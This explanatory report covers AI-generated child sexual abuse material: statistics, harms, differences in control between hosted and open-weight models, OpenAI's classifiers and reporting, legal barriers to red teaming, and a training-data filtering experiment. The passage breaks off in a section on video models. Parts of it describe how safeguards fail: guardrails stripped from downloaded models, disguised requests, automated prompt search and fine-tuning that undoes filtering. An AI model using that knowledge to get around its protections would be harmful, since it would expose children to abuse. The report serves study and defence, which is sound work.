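# AI-generated child sexual abuse material: what model providers, protest campaigns and law enforcement can and cannot stop

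## What AI-generated child sexual abuse material is and who controls the models that make it

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a person under 18, though the legal definition varies by country. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model, a program that produces pictures, video, sound or text on request. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that assesses reported CSAM and works to remove it from the internet, began monitoring AI-generated CSAM in early 2023. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) uses the term for any CSAM produced "with assistance from, or entirely by" a generative system, which includes both doctored school photographs and entirely generated scenes.

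How much a provider (the company that develops a model) can do about this depends largely on where the model runs. The provider can read and refuse requests when the model runs on its own computers, but not when people download the model and run it themselves.

UK law bans all such material but classifies it by how realistic it looks. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that the law treats AI images indistinguishable from photographs as photographs, and puts cartoons and other obviously artificial pictures in a separate class of "prohibited" images. The IWF's headline figures count only the realistic images. Some EU member states do not outlaw AI-generated material at all, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and in the United States free-speech law may protect some images that show no real child.

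### Real children, past victims and children who do not exist

The most direct harm comes from altered photographs of real children. Nudification, the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear nude, needs only an ordinary picture like those families and schools post every day. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the CSAM reports that American law requires companies to file. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to the child. Other offenders are strangers who use the fake images for blackmail. In some cases NCMEC has seen, a child refused to send a nude image, and the offender then generated one and used it to demand real ones.

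The person who makes the image is often a classmate. The US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) describes a federal complaint that a 16-year-old girl filed in New Jersey. She alleges that classmates took photographs she had posted of herself at 14 and ran them through a nudification service, and that she cannot find out how widely the resulting images have spread.

AI harms children whose abuse police have already documented in a different way. Offenders adapt a model to existing abuse images of a particular child, then generate scenes that never happened. The existing images are already hard for victims to live with. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* mentions one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to the centre. An adapted model can generate an unlimited number of new images. In 2025, IWF analysts found subscription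 sites that offered customers a choice of models, some clearly based on the likenesses of known victims.

It is harder to say who is hurt by fully synthetic images, which depict no identifiable child. One common answer is the children whose abuse the model learned from. Some models have learned from images of real abuse, but *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, points out that a model can instead combine what it learned separately from adult pornography and from innocent pictures of children. The IWF argues in *Harm without limits* that the material also feeds sexual interest in children, normalises extreme violence and raises the risk that a viewer goes on to abuse a child in person. It bases that report mainly on its own staff's expertise, so the claim about later offending is best read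 as the judgement of people who see the material daily, not as a measured effect.

The burden on police is easier to establish, and all three kinds of image add to it. Investigators search abuse images for clues to where a child is. If the child does not exist, the search takes time that a real child needed. If someone has partly edited a real image, Kale and colleagues note, investigators may be unable to tell whether it shows ongoing abuse, a survivor police found years ago, or a fake. Most of the old visual signs of AI generation have gone. Until recently IWF analysts could point to an over-polished look, but in 2025 they were also seeing AI images as grainy and badly lit as ordinary snapshots. Often they know an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never took place.

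Automation helps less with AI-generated images than with older material. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. NCMEC uses it to set aside duplicates so that staff can concentrate on new imagery, where a child may still be in danger. A newly generated image has no entry on the list, so it is grouped with the new imagery that staff treat as urgent. AI-generated material also causes problems in court. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-made and shows no real child.

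### Hosted, licensed and downloadable models

People get access to a model in one of three ways. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and people use it through the provider's own website or app. Under licensed access, another company's app sends users' requests to the provider's hosted model, which returns the results. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine what it produces), and run and change the model without the provider's involvement.

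| | Hosted model | Licensed access | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a request | The provider | The app, and the provider when the request reaches its computers | Whoever runs the copy, which may be only the user |
| Who can refuse it | The provider | Either of them | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can ban the user | The provider | The app; the provider can cut off the whole app, and can single out one user only if the app passes on who is asking | The operator of an app built on the copy; on a private computer, nobody |
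| Who can withdraw the model | The provider | The provider, by ending the app's access | Nobody completely: the provider can stop distributing it, but existing copies keep working |

One company controls a hosted model. It can check requests and outputs with classifiers, programs that judge whether a request or an image belongs to a forbidden category, and it can close the account of anyone who keeps requesting forbidden material. US law requires the company to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once it becomes aware of it. A report's usefulness depends on what the company includes. More than half of the 2025 reports from Amazon's AI division, and more than half of those from xAI, the maker of the Grok model, lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC saw marked improvement from both in early 2026.

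Licensed access splits control between the model provider and the app's operator. Requests still pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can technically inspect and refuse them. But the app's operator knows who the user is, what that person has asked for before and how the service is advertised, while the provider may see only requests under the app's name. The provider's strongest sanction is to end the app's access, which cuts off all of the app's users at once. A provider that runs weaker filters on this traffic than on its own website, or leaves the filtering to the app, has given up control it could have kept.

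Once a provider releases a model's weights, it can no longer control how people use the model. It can build in safeguards before release, but Kale and colleagues describe content moderation as infeasible in such deployments, safety filters as vulnerable and protective training as easy to reverse. NAAG cites research by the security firms SentinelOne and Censys that found hundreds of instances in which someone had explicitly removed a model's guardrails. A company that builds a public app on a downloaded model still sees users' requests and could refuse them. It also depends on web hosts, payment processors and app stores, which outsiders can pressure. But when a person runs the model on a private computer, no company is in a position to see or refuse the requests. The American reporting system relies on companies detecting material that passes through their own servers, and NAAG observes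 that in this case no material does.

### What the IWF and NCMEC figures count

Two sets of numbers dominate public discussion of the scale of the problem, and they measure quite different things.

The IWF counts items that its analysts have viewed and judged illegal under UK law. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos as showing child sexual abuse. These came from 491 reports, with an average of about 16 items per report. In 2024 there were 193 reports. The 2025 total included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe class in UK law, compared with 43% of the other illegal videos they saw in 2025.

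Although videos increased sharply in 2025, the combined total of AI-generated stills and videos rose by only 14%, the IWF reported in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The total for 2024 and 2025 together was 15,036, so the 2024 figure must have been about 7,000, nearly all of it stills. Stills therefore fell by roughly a third in 2025, to 4,586. IWF analysts suspect that producers switched from stills to videos as new downloadable video models appeared, though the charity does not record this systematically.

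*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it gave for the whole of 2025. The IWF's annual data put the 2025 figure slightly higher, at 4,586, which hardly affects the comparison. These figures count only still images, so they are not comparable with the 8,029, and 2025 was a low year for stills. The rise from 2024 is smaller but still steep, as the IWF found about nine-tenths as many images in six months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

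The IWF says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so these figures are not an estimate of how much AI-generated CSAM exists. They also don't show how many children are depicted, because one child may appear many times and some creators produce large sets of images of the same child. AI-generated stills made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF acted on in 2025.

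NCMEC's figures are far larger and much easier to misread. They count reports to its CyberTipline, the national channel for suspected child sexual exploitation. A report, submitted by a company or a member of the public, may contain many files or none, and the form for companies has had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) announced 440,419 AI-related reports for January to June 2025, up from 6,835 in the same months of 2024, and gave no breakdown. Many readers took this to mean a huge number of AI-generated images.

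Most of the reports did not involve AI-generated material. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article that also ran as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), that hundreds of thousands of them came from Amazon, which had been scanning material from the public web before training its models on it. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society on the day of the article, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year involved no AI-generated CSAM, using a New York Times total of 485,000 that is somewhat higher than NCMEC's own. Pfefferkorn blamed both Amazon and the ambiguous checkbox on NCMEC's form. NCMEC replied that a better form would help only if companies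 chose to fill it in, and that Amazon's reports had not even included the files in question.

In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected CSAM in training data, using a deliberately loose matching threshold. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 of them, judged the other 99.60% to be false positives and retracted those. Amazon repeated these figures in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley.

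NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in 2025:

| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data scans | 1.1 million, nearly all since retracted |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a text request | over 30,000 |
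| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through an AI tool, with no text request | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as abusive chats | over 3,000 |
| AI involved in some unclear way | over 133,000 |

About three-quarters of the reports concerned training data, and after Amazon's retractions only about 16,000 of those remain. The categories that describe users making, altering or possessing the material total about 182,000 reports. That is a serious number, but it does not distinguish attempts that a service blocked from those that produced an image. A provider that watches its users closely will file more reports than a careless one, so a rising count may partly reflect better detection. Kale and colleagues, specialists writing in 2026, still mistakenly describe the 440,000 as reports of AI-generated material.

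A count that NCMEC's staff made by examining files is a better guide to the images themselves. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files had flagged just over 11,000. Even the larger figure covers only files that someone noticed and sent in, and companies can notice only what reaches their servers.

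Surveys come closer to measuring prevalence, at least for altered photographs. Kale and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nude images. Such a survey counts only victims who know the image exists.

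## What a provider can do on its own service: OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs its image and video services on its own computers, so it can step in at several points between a user's request and the finished image or video. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) is the company's own account of these safeguards. It gives no failure rates, so outside research is a better guide to what the safeguards miss.

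### Refusals and classifiers

OpenAI's first safeguard is to train its models not to produce harmful text, images, audio or video, so they should refuse an open request for abuse images. It also tries to remove CSAM from the training data beforehand. Training makes a refusal likely but cannot guarantee one. Kale and colleagues point out that models learn to refuse from examples that resemble the requests they will face, and that examples written by safety staff may not match what offenders ask for. They consider text-to-image models particularly vulnerable to requests that disguise their purpose.

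Refusing a request stops one image but does not alert anyone to the person who asked for it. OpenAI relies on classifiers to flag that person by checking requests and their context. Companies with hosted models also use classifiers on outputs, according to Kale and colleagues. These can catch an abusive image even when the request looked harmless.

OpenAI's child-safety specialists review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. This keeps most private conversations away from human readers, but an attempt the classifiers miss will probably never reach a reviewer. More accurate classifiers are hard to build because they need real offender data that most organisations cannot legally hold. Organisations that have the data lack a public benchmark for comparing their results.

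### Checks on uploaded images

ChatGPT accepts images, videos and files, and OpenAI has found users uploading existing abuse material and asking the model to describe it. The company therefore checks uploads as well as requests. It compares the uploads with fingerprints of known CSAM supplied by its own child-safety team and by Thorn.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for app developers, explains that this kind of hash matching still works after someone has resized or compressed a file. NCMEC also keeps a list of hashes for AI-generated CSAM, so a synthetic image that someone has already reported can be matched when it turns up again. Hash matching can't detect a new image or an ordinary photograph that someone uploads for nudification. The photograph is legal, and only the accompanying request shows what the user wants.

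OpenAI has used a classifier made by Thorn to find abuse images that are not on any list. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* compares two ways of building such classifiers. Some developers train the classifier on real CSAM, with help from an organisation that may lawfully hold it. Others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, which avoids the legal problem but misses images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

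In November 2026 OpenAI released its own image classifier, developed with NCMEC's assistance, and offered it free to vetted organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the classifier on images users had uploaded, and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag about 520 and still find about 100. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%, and reviewers would look at about 420 innocent images instead of 900. But the comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed.

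Outside companies tested the classifier too, each in its own way:

- fal, which hosts generative models, had reviewers check the classifier's high-confidence flags. They confirmed 72% as previously unknown CSAM.
- invideo AI, a video-making service, found that one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

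These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be ranked. Only SafetyKit's is a detection rate, and it covers only drawings and animations. The classifier also separately flags images that may be AI-generated, which could help with the sorting problem that NCMEC and the police face.

OpenAI published a model card (a document describing how a model was built and tested) with the classifier, which is unusual in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers to find unknown CSAM, and that the makers had been reluctant to publish evidence of how well their classifiers worked.

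### Bans, warnings and reports to NCMEC

OpenAI says it bans any user who tries to generate or upload CSAM and reports every instance to NCMEC, including both uploads and requests. It also bans people who seek sexual stories or role-play about minors, and reports those accounts when apparent CSAM is involved. Because banned users can open new accounts, an investigations team looks for people who come back.

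Since November 2026, ChatGPT has also shown people who appear to be looking for abusive material a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. This is milder than the immediate ban for generating or uploading CSAM, and is meant to deter some people before they offend. Academics from the University of Kent and the University of Tasmania, who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, advised OpenAI on the approach.

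US law requires companies that develop or host AI models to report CSAM to NCMEC and preserve the related records. The federal reporting statute does not require them to search for CSAM, so OpenAI scans voluntarily but must report what it finds.

In 2024, Congress extended the record-keeping requirement to a year through the REPORT Act. Mithani (2025) explains in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that police had struggled to pursue cases because companies previously had to keep the data for only a short time.

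In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI recommends that a company's report identify the account, include the file and the request, give the location and time, and say whether the material is confirmed as AI-generated, suspected to be or of unknown origin. It also recommends one report per user or incident, so that investigators do not have to piece a case together from separate reports for each file. NCMEC's single "Generative AI" checkbox could not capture most of these details.

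OpenAI's child exploitation reports have risen steeply. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and those for 2026 from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

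Reports rose nearly eightyfold in the first year and by 69% in the second. The reported content includes both uploads and requests, so the totals are not counts of abuse images that OpenAI's models produced. They are not counts of offenders either, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one item, and it includes follow-up reports. More users, more ways to upload files and better detection would all raise the numbers. The table does show that a hosted service can detect and report attempts on a large scale.

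### The 2024 commitments

OpenAI's safeguards broadly follow Safety by Design, a set of voluntary commitments drawn up in 2024 by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic all adopted them.

The commitments apply before, during and after a model's release. During development, companies should keep CSAM out of the training data, test whether the model can produce abuse material and find ways to mark its output as AI-generated. When they release a model, they should guard against abusive requests and images, and take responsibility for the models they host for others. Afterwards, they should stop their services from spreading tools built for abuse and keep investing in detection as offenders' methods change.

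Most of what is publicly known about compliance comes from the companies themselves. Thorn collects their accounts in progress reports, and Kale and colleagues, some of whom work at Thorn, draw on the report covering April 2024 to April 2025. Companies said they avoid websites known to host CSAM when gathering training data, direct users who ask for illegal content to sources of help, and block uploads of models known to be built for abuse. Testing was less common on platforms that host other people's models, which mostly removed harmful models after someone flagged them and did not evaluate models before offering them. Outsiders have few ways to check whether any of these safeguards work, and companies have little incentive to give them the access they would need.

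Kale and colleagues also looked at the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or similar document. Only two of the nine, both for versions of OpenAI's Sora video generator, reported any evaluation aimed at CSAM. A company may have safeguards that it does not document, so the audit is evidence of how open companies are, not of how safe their models are. Some secrecy may also be justified, because offenders can find weak models using the same documents that help customers find well-protected ones.

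Attorneys general Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah argue in the foreword to OpenAI's 2026 recommendations that any voluntary framework is only as strong as its specific commitments and the industry's willingness to be held accountable for them. The public record on the 2024 commitments is thin by that standard, because it shows that companies have adopted many of the measures but rarely shows how well they work.

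### Why developers cannot test the real thing

The commitment to test models for CSAM is especially hard to keep. Developers normally find a model's weaknesses by red teaming, which means trying to make it produce harmful output as a hostile user would. With CSAM, a successful attack would itself be a crime, because US law makes no general exception for safety testers. OpenAI says the ban extends to red teaming with simulated material. As the previous section noted, free-speech law may protect some images that show no real child, but a tester cannot know in advance what a model will produce.

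Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, mainly from a US perspective:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC and the IWF | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Access fingerprints of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
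| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Companies are allowed to use CSAM only in narrow cases. A company may, for example, be allowed to turn CSAM found on its own platform into numerical summaries and use those to train a detector. The most direct test of a model is to check whether it can generate CSAM, but only law enforcement is allowed to do that, and it may lack the money or technical expertise. Hotlines, which hold CSAM lawfully, are not allowed to run the test, and neither are the model's developers, who know the model best.

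Some developers test substitutes, and others avoid such testing altogether. One substitute is to check whether a model can depict children and, separately, nude adults. Thorn says a model that can do both should be treated as able to combine them. Kale and colleagues tested this idea with harmless features. They trained models on pictures of blonde people without glasses and of other people with glasses, and the models could then generate blonde people wearing glasses, a combination absent from the training pictures. The result supports treating the two abilities as a warning sign, but it cannot show whether the refusals and classifiers on a finished service would stop a real offender.

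Few companies discuss their testing publicly. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but it did not describe their method. Thorn avoids some research because it is unsure which parts are legal. When one of its classifiers performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and view the material.

A newer technique tests image models without generating images. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with Thorn to examine the small add-ons that people use to specialise a model, according to a July 2026 press release reproduced in WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The researchers feed random data into the model and measure how the add-on changes its internal calculations, stopping before a picture forms. They then compare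 the pattern with those of add-ons already known to produce CSAM, other harmful images or safe content. In tests on variants of three types of model, the method identified every one that someone had adapted to generate CSAM.

That could be very useful to a website that hosts models for download, since it could screen them before publication. It is less useful to OpenAI because it only detects whether someone has specialised a model for abuse. A provider needs to know whether determined users can get abuse material from a general-purpose model despite the filters around it.

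### Legal protection for testers

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess an AI model optimised to produce CSAM, but it also creates a Technology Testing Defence. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Secretary of State may permit relevant organisations to possess such models for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what the models can do in order to prevent future crime. The defence does not protect researchers or organisations without that permission.

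The United States had no federal equivalent when Mithani surveyed the options in September 2025. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who analysed NCMEC's AI figures, argued for a narrow law that would let technology companies red team their models without fear of prosecution. The main objection is that offenders could pose as safety staff, so Pfefferkorn would protect only a particular company's employees and contractors.

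Quicker routes offer less legal protection. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. An executive order is another option, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Arkansas's possession law has an exception for testing, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution.

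OpenAI was still asking for legal protection in April 2026. It wants states to shield good-faith detection, reporting and red teaming, and the federal government to protect red teaming that involves images. It says the shield should not cover negligent or reckless conduct. OpenAI has an interest in reducing its own legal risk, but Pfefferkorn independently reaches much the same conclusion.

Bills in Congress have dealt with neighbouring problems:

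- The PROACTIV AI Data Act, as Senator Cornyn's office describes it, would give limited protection to companies that follow official guidance on screening training data for known CSAM. It addresses the accidental handling of existing images, not the deliberate generation of new ones.
- The U.S. Congress' *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police.
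- Senator Mark Warner's bill, which PolicyRisk's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* summarises, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI that generates CSAM. It would also require benchmarks and testing from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that sets technical standards. Those tests would run into the same legal obstacle unless they relied on substitutes or the institute had permission to generate the material.

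### Beyond the provider's computers

Better testing would strengthen OpenAI's safeguards, but each would still work only when the request, the upload or the finished image passes through a computer that OpenAI controls.

When developers license OpenAI's hosted models for their apps, OpenAI holds them responsible for their users. If it sees an app's user trying to generate or upload CSAM, it notifies the developer, who can ban that person. If the problem persists, OpenAI bans the developer. It encourages developers to include with each request a code that represents the individual user without revealing a name. The code lets OpenAI trace abuse to one person and makes it less likely to disrupt the whole app.

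OpenAI can only help rival services that want its help. It has joined Lantern, a programme of the Tech Coalition, an industry group for online child safety, in which companies share warning signs of child sexual exploitation. Those OpenAI shares may help another member recognise a user OpenAI has banned. Any vetted company can also ask to use the new classifier. A service that makes its money from nudification has no reason to join Lantern or request the classifier.

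None of these measures applies to a model downloaded to a private computer. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material comes from models that anyone can download.

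## Filtering children out of training data: an experiment and Stability AI's reversal

A company that plans to let people download a model cannot count on refusing requests or closing accounts later, so most of what it can do comes before release. The obvious place to start is the training data, because the pictures and captions in it shape what an image model learns to generate.

Companies that adopted the 2024 Safety by Design commitments already try to keep CSAM out of their training data. This matters to the children in the images, but it does not stop a model from generating new CSAM. Kale and colleagues showed, using blonde people and glasses, that a model can combine features it learned separately. A model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may therefore be able to generate abuse images without having seen one.

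To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of the two ingredients from the training data. Sexually explicit conduct is hard to define, so it is hard to filter reliably. Children are easier to define, but they appear in many ordinary pictures. A more drastic option is to remove all people. Nichol and colleagues did this with an earlier image model and then could not get it to produce any people, but few customers want an image generator that can't depict them.

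Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which drew up the commitments, recommend removing children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Even an imperfect filter might help, because Kale and colleagues found that a model combines two features only once it has seen enough examples. They leave open whether removing, for instance, 99.9% of the dangerous images would be enough.

### An experiment with children wearing glasses

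Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran the first test of whether removing children from training data works, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They could not lawfully generate CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless proxy, with the glasses standing in for sexual conduct. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer sees that person as a child.

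To find the images of children, the researchers first tested more than 20 automated detection methods on two collections of captioned web images, using samples that people had labelled by hand. Some methods estimated age from faces, others answered questions about the picture or searched the caption, and the best combined image and caption. The top method found 93.9% of the images of children in one sample, and a different method found 92.4% in the other.

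Commercial models learn from billions of images. If 7% of a collection of 2 billion images show a child, the best method, with its 94% detection rate, would still leave more than 8 million of them in place. Creţu and colleagues estimate that checking a collection of that size one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Some methods can run on many machines at once, which saves time but costs more.

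The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on a full collection and the other on the filtered version, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The best detector was too slow and expensive for the larger collection, so they used one that caught about 87% of the child images. They then asked the models for images of a child wearing glasses and recruited people to rate how confident they were that each image showed one. An attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

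### How many attempts an offender would need

Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of attempts someone would need to get the image they want. Let r be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − r, and the probability that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success within n attempts is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

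The researchers look for the smallest n that brings this to at least 95%, which is roughly 3 divided by r when r is small. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that each attempt takes ten seconds.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | about 2 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | about 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 8 hours |
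| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 3.5 days |

Halving r only doubles the work, so a defence has to cut r by orders of magnitude to delay an offender much. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might aim for a delay of about 20 years. If each attempt takes ten seconds, r would have to be about 1 in 20 million.

The filtered models were far from that. Twelve attempts gave a 95% chance of success with the model trained on the smaller collection, and nine did with the model trained on the larger one. By the formula, r was at least 0.22 for the first model and 0.28 for the second. When the researchers automated the search for effective requests, the number of attempts needed fell to nine and seven, respectively. To bring r down to 1 in 10,000, the filter would have had to make success about 2,000 times rarer.

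Creţu and colleagues take the lower numbers for the larger collection as a sign that filtering would work even less well at commercial scale. This is plausible because a filter with a fixed miss rate leaves more children in a larger collection. But the larger collection also had the weaker filter, which may explain part of the difference.

Filtering did have one substantial effect. Raters judged the children in the filtered models' images to be more than seven years older, at about 15 on average instead of 7 or 8. Sexual images of a 15-year-old are still CSAM, but making younger children harder to depict has some value.

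To estimate what a perfect filter would achieve, the researchers asked an existing image model for a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of their requests produced the character, so a perfect filter might block direct requests to a hosted model. But modifying the model later undoes even perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods offer limited protection for closed models, whose weights the provider keeps private, and none for open-weight models.

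Even limited protection from filtering can help a provider that has other safeguards, because each extra attempt it forces on an offender is another chance to catch them. If a hosted service's classifiers detect one forbidden request in ten, and attempts are independent, the same formula gives a 72% chance of detecting at least one of 12 attempts, and near certainty for 100. A person who learns how to avoid the classifiers would be less likely to be caught. Creţu and colleagues did not test filtering in combination with other safeguards, and they doubt that small barriers will deter people who are already willing to break the law.

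### The cost to ordinary users and the limits of the proxy

Filtering also removes images without children. The method that found 93.9% of child images wrongly flagged 35% of the others, which meant almost two mistaken removals for every correct one in the test sample. The filter the researchers used for training removed about 27% of each collection.

Standard measures of overall image quality barely changed, so the researchers looked at three subjects that often appear alongside children: women, mothers and playgrounds. With one of the two collections, filtering made it harder to get a recognisable playground, and pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings than photographs. With both collections, the mothers looked older. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others, including a shortage of playgrounds with the other collection. A larger collection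 would probably make playgrounds easier to generate again, but Creţu and colleagues expect the remaining pictures to be skewed however large the collection is.

The glasses are an imperfect stand-in for sexual abuse. Most of the test images showed faces, and any visible bodies were clothed, so the experiment provides little evidence about poses or images with no face. CSAM is also a more complex combination of concepts, and a model that can put glasses on a child may not be able to produce it. But commercial models are trained on far more data and are better at combining concepts. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

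The filter was meant to leave a model unable to depict children, but the filtered models could do so within a handful of attempts. That is stronger evidence that the filter failed than a better result would have been that the models were safe. Even if they had needed thousands of attempts, nobody could have concluded that they were unable to generate CSAM, because only law enforcement may lawfully test that. Deciding what counted as success also took judgement, as the raters did not always agree on whether an image showed a child wearing glasses.

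### Stability AI's filtered release

Stability AI, a start-up that lets people download its models, had tried filtering on a commercial scale three years earlier. It released the first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe its training data as weakly curated internet material that contained a substantial amount of pornography and some CSAM. The model came with a filter for sexual images, but users could disable it on their own copies.

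For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes what the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." ("NSFW", or "not safe for work", means sexual material.) Like Creţu and colleagues, Mostaque saw the problem as having both in one model, but his company removed the sexual images rather than the images of children.

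Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reports that some users immediately protested, with accusations of censorship. One group planned to raise money for models without restrictions, arguing that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting particular subjects. Mostaque replied that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that included both children and sexual content.

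Users also complained because version 2.0 was worse at imitating celebrities and named artists. Mostaque attributed this to a change in the component that interprets users' text, so it is hard to know how much of the anger the filter on sexual content caused.

Stability AI began relaxing its filter within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a new version with "less restrictive dataset filtering". The company still removed adult content, but less aggressively, because the original filter had removed so many pictures of people that users struggled to generate them. Creţu and colleagues later measured much the same side effect, which was a legitimate reason to adjust the filter.

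Stability AI seems to have made a bigger change in July 2023, when it released another generation of the model. The model's technical report gave no details about sexual content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used the model that the company had resumed including such content. Stability AI has not confirmed this. In WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (July 2026), a lawyer suing the company alleges that it dropped the restriction for profit. The company did not respond to WHYY's request for comment.

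The evidence about use comes from a large website where people share modified versions of image models. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 variants of the first generation tagged for sexual content, and only 186 of the second. The tag marks sexual content in general, not CSAM specifically.

The number of sexual variants fell by more than 99% from the first generation to the second, mostly because few people wanted to build on the second-generation model. The ratios in the study imply about 76,000 non-sexual variants of the first generation and only about 900 of the second. For every 100 non-sexual variants, there were 49 sexual ones in the first generation, 20 in the second and 69 in the generation released in July 2023. This ratio fell by more than half when the company filtered, and rose again afterwards. Other changes in version 2.0 may also have contributed to the declines in both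 the number and the ratio.

The modest fall is consistent with filtering giving open-weight models no protection, because the two studies measured different things. Creţu and colleagues tested what a determined person could do with a filtered model, whereas the usage figures record what people chose to do. Users who wanted sexual images had little reason to work around the filter when they could keep using the first generation. The figures also do not show that the filtered release reduced abuse, since some of it may have continued on the older model.

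### Video models and releases that nobody can recall

In 2025, as AI-generated abuse videos surged, the developers of video models faced the same choice.

Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten popular families of open-weight video models on general and adult discussion forums, on the model-sharing website and on an archive of that website. Two families made up 86% of the results on the adult forums. One of them also made up 62% of the sexual model variants on the sharing website and its archive, and 94% of the sexual videos on the website alone.

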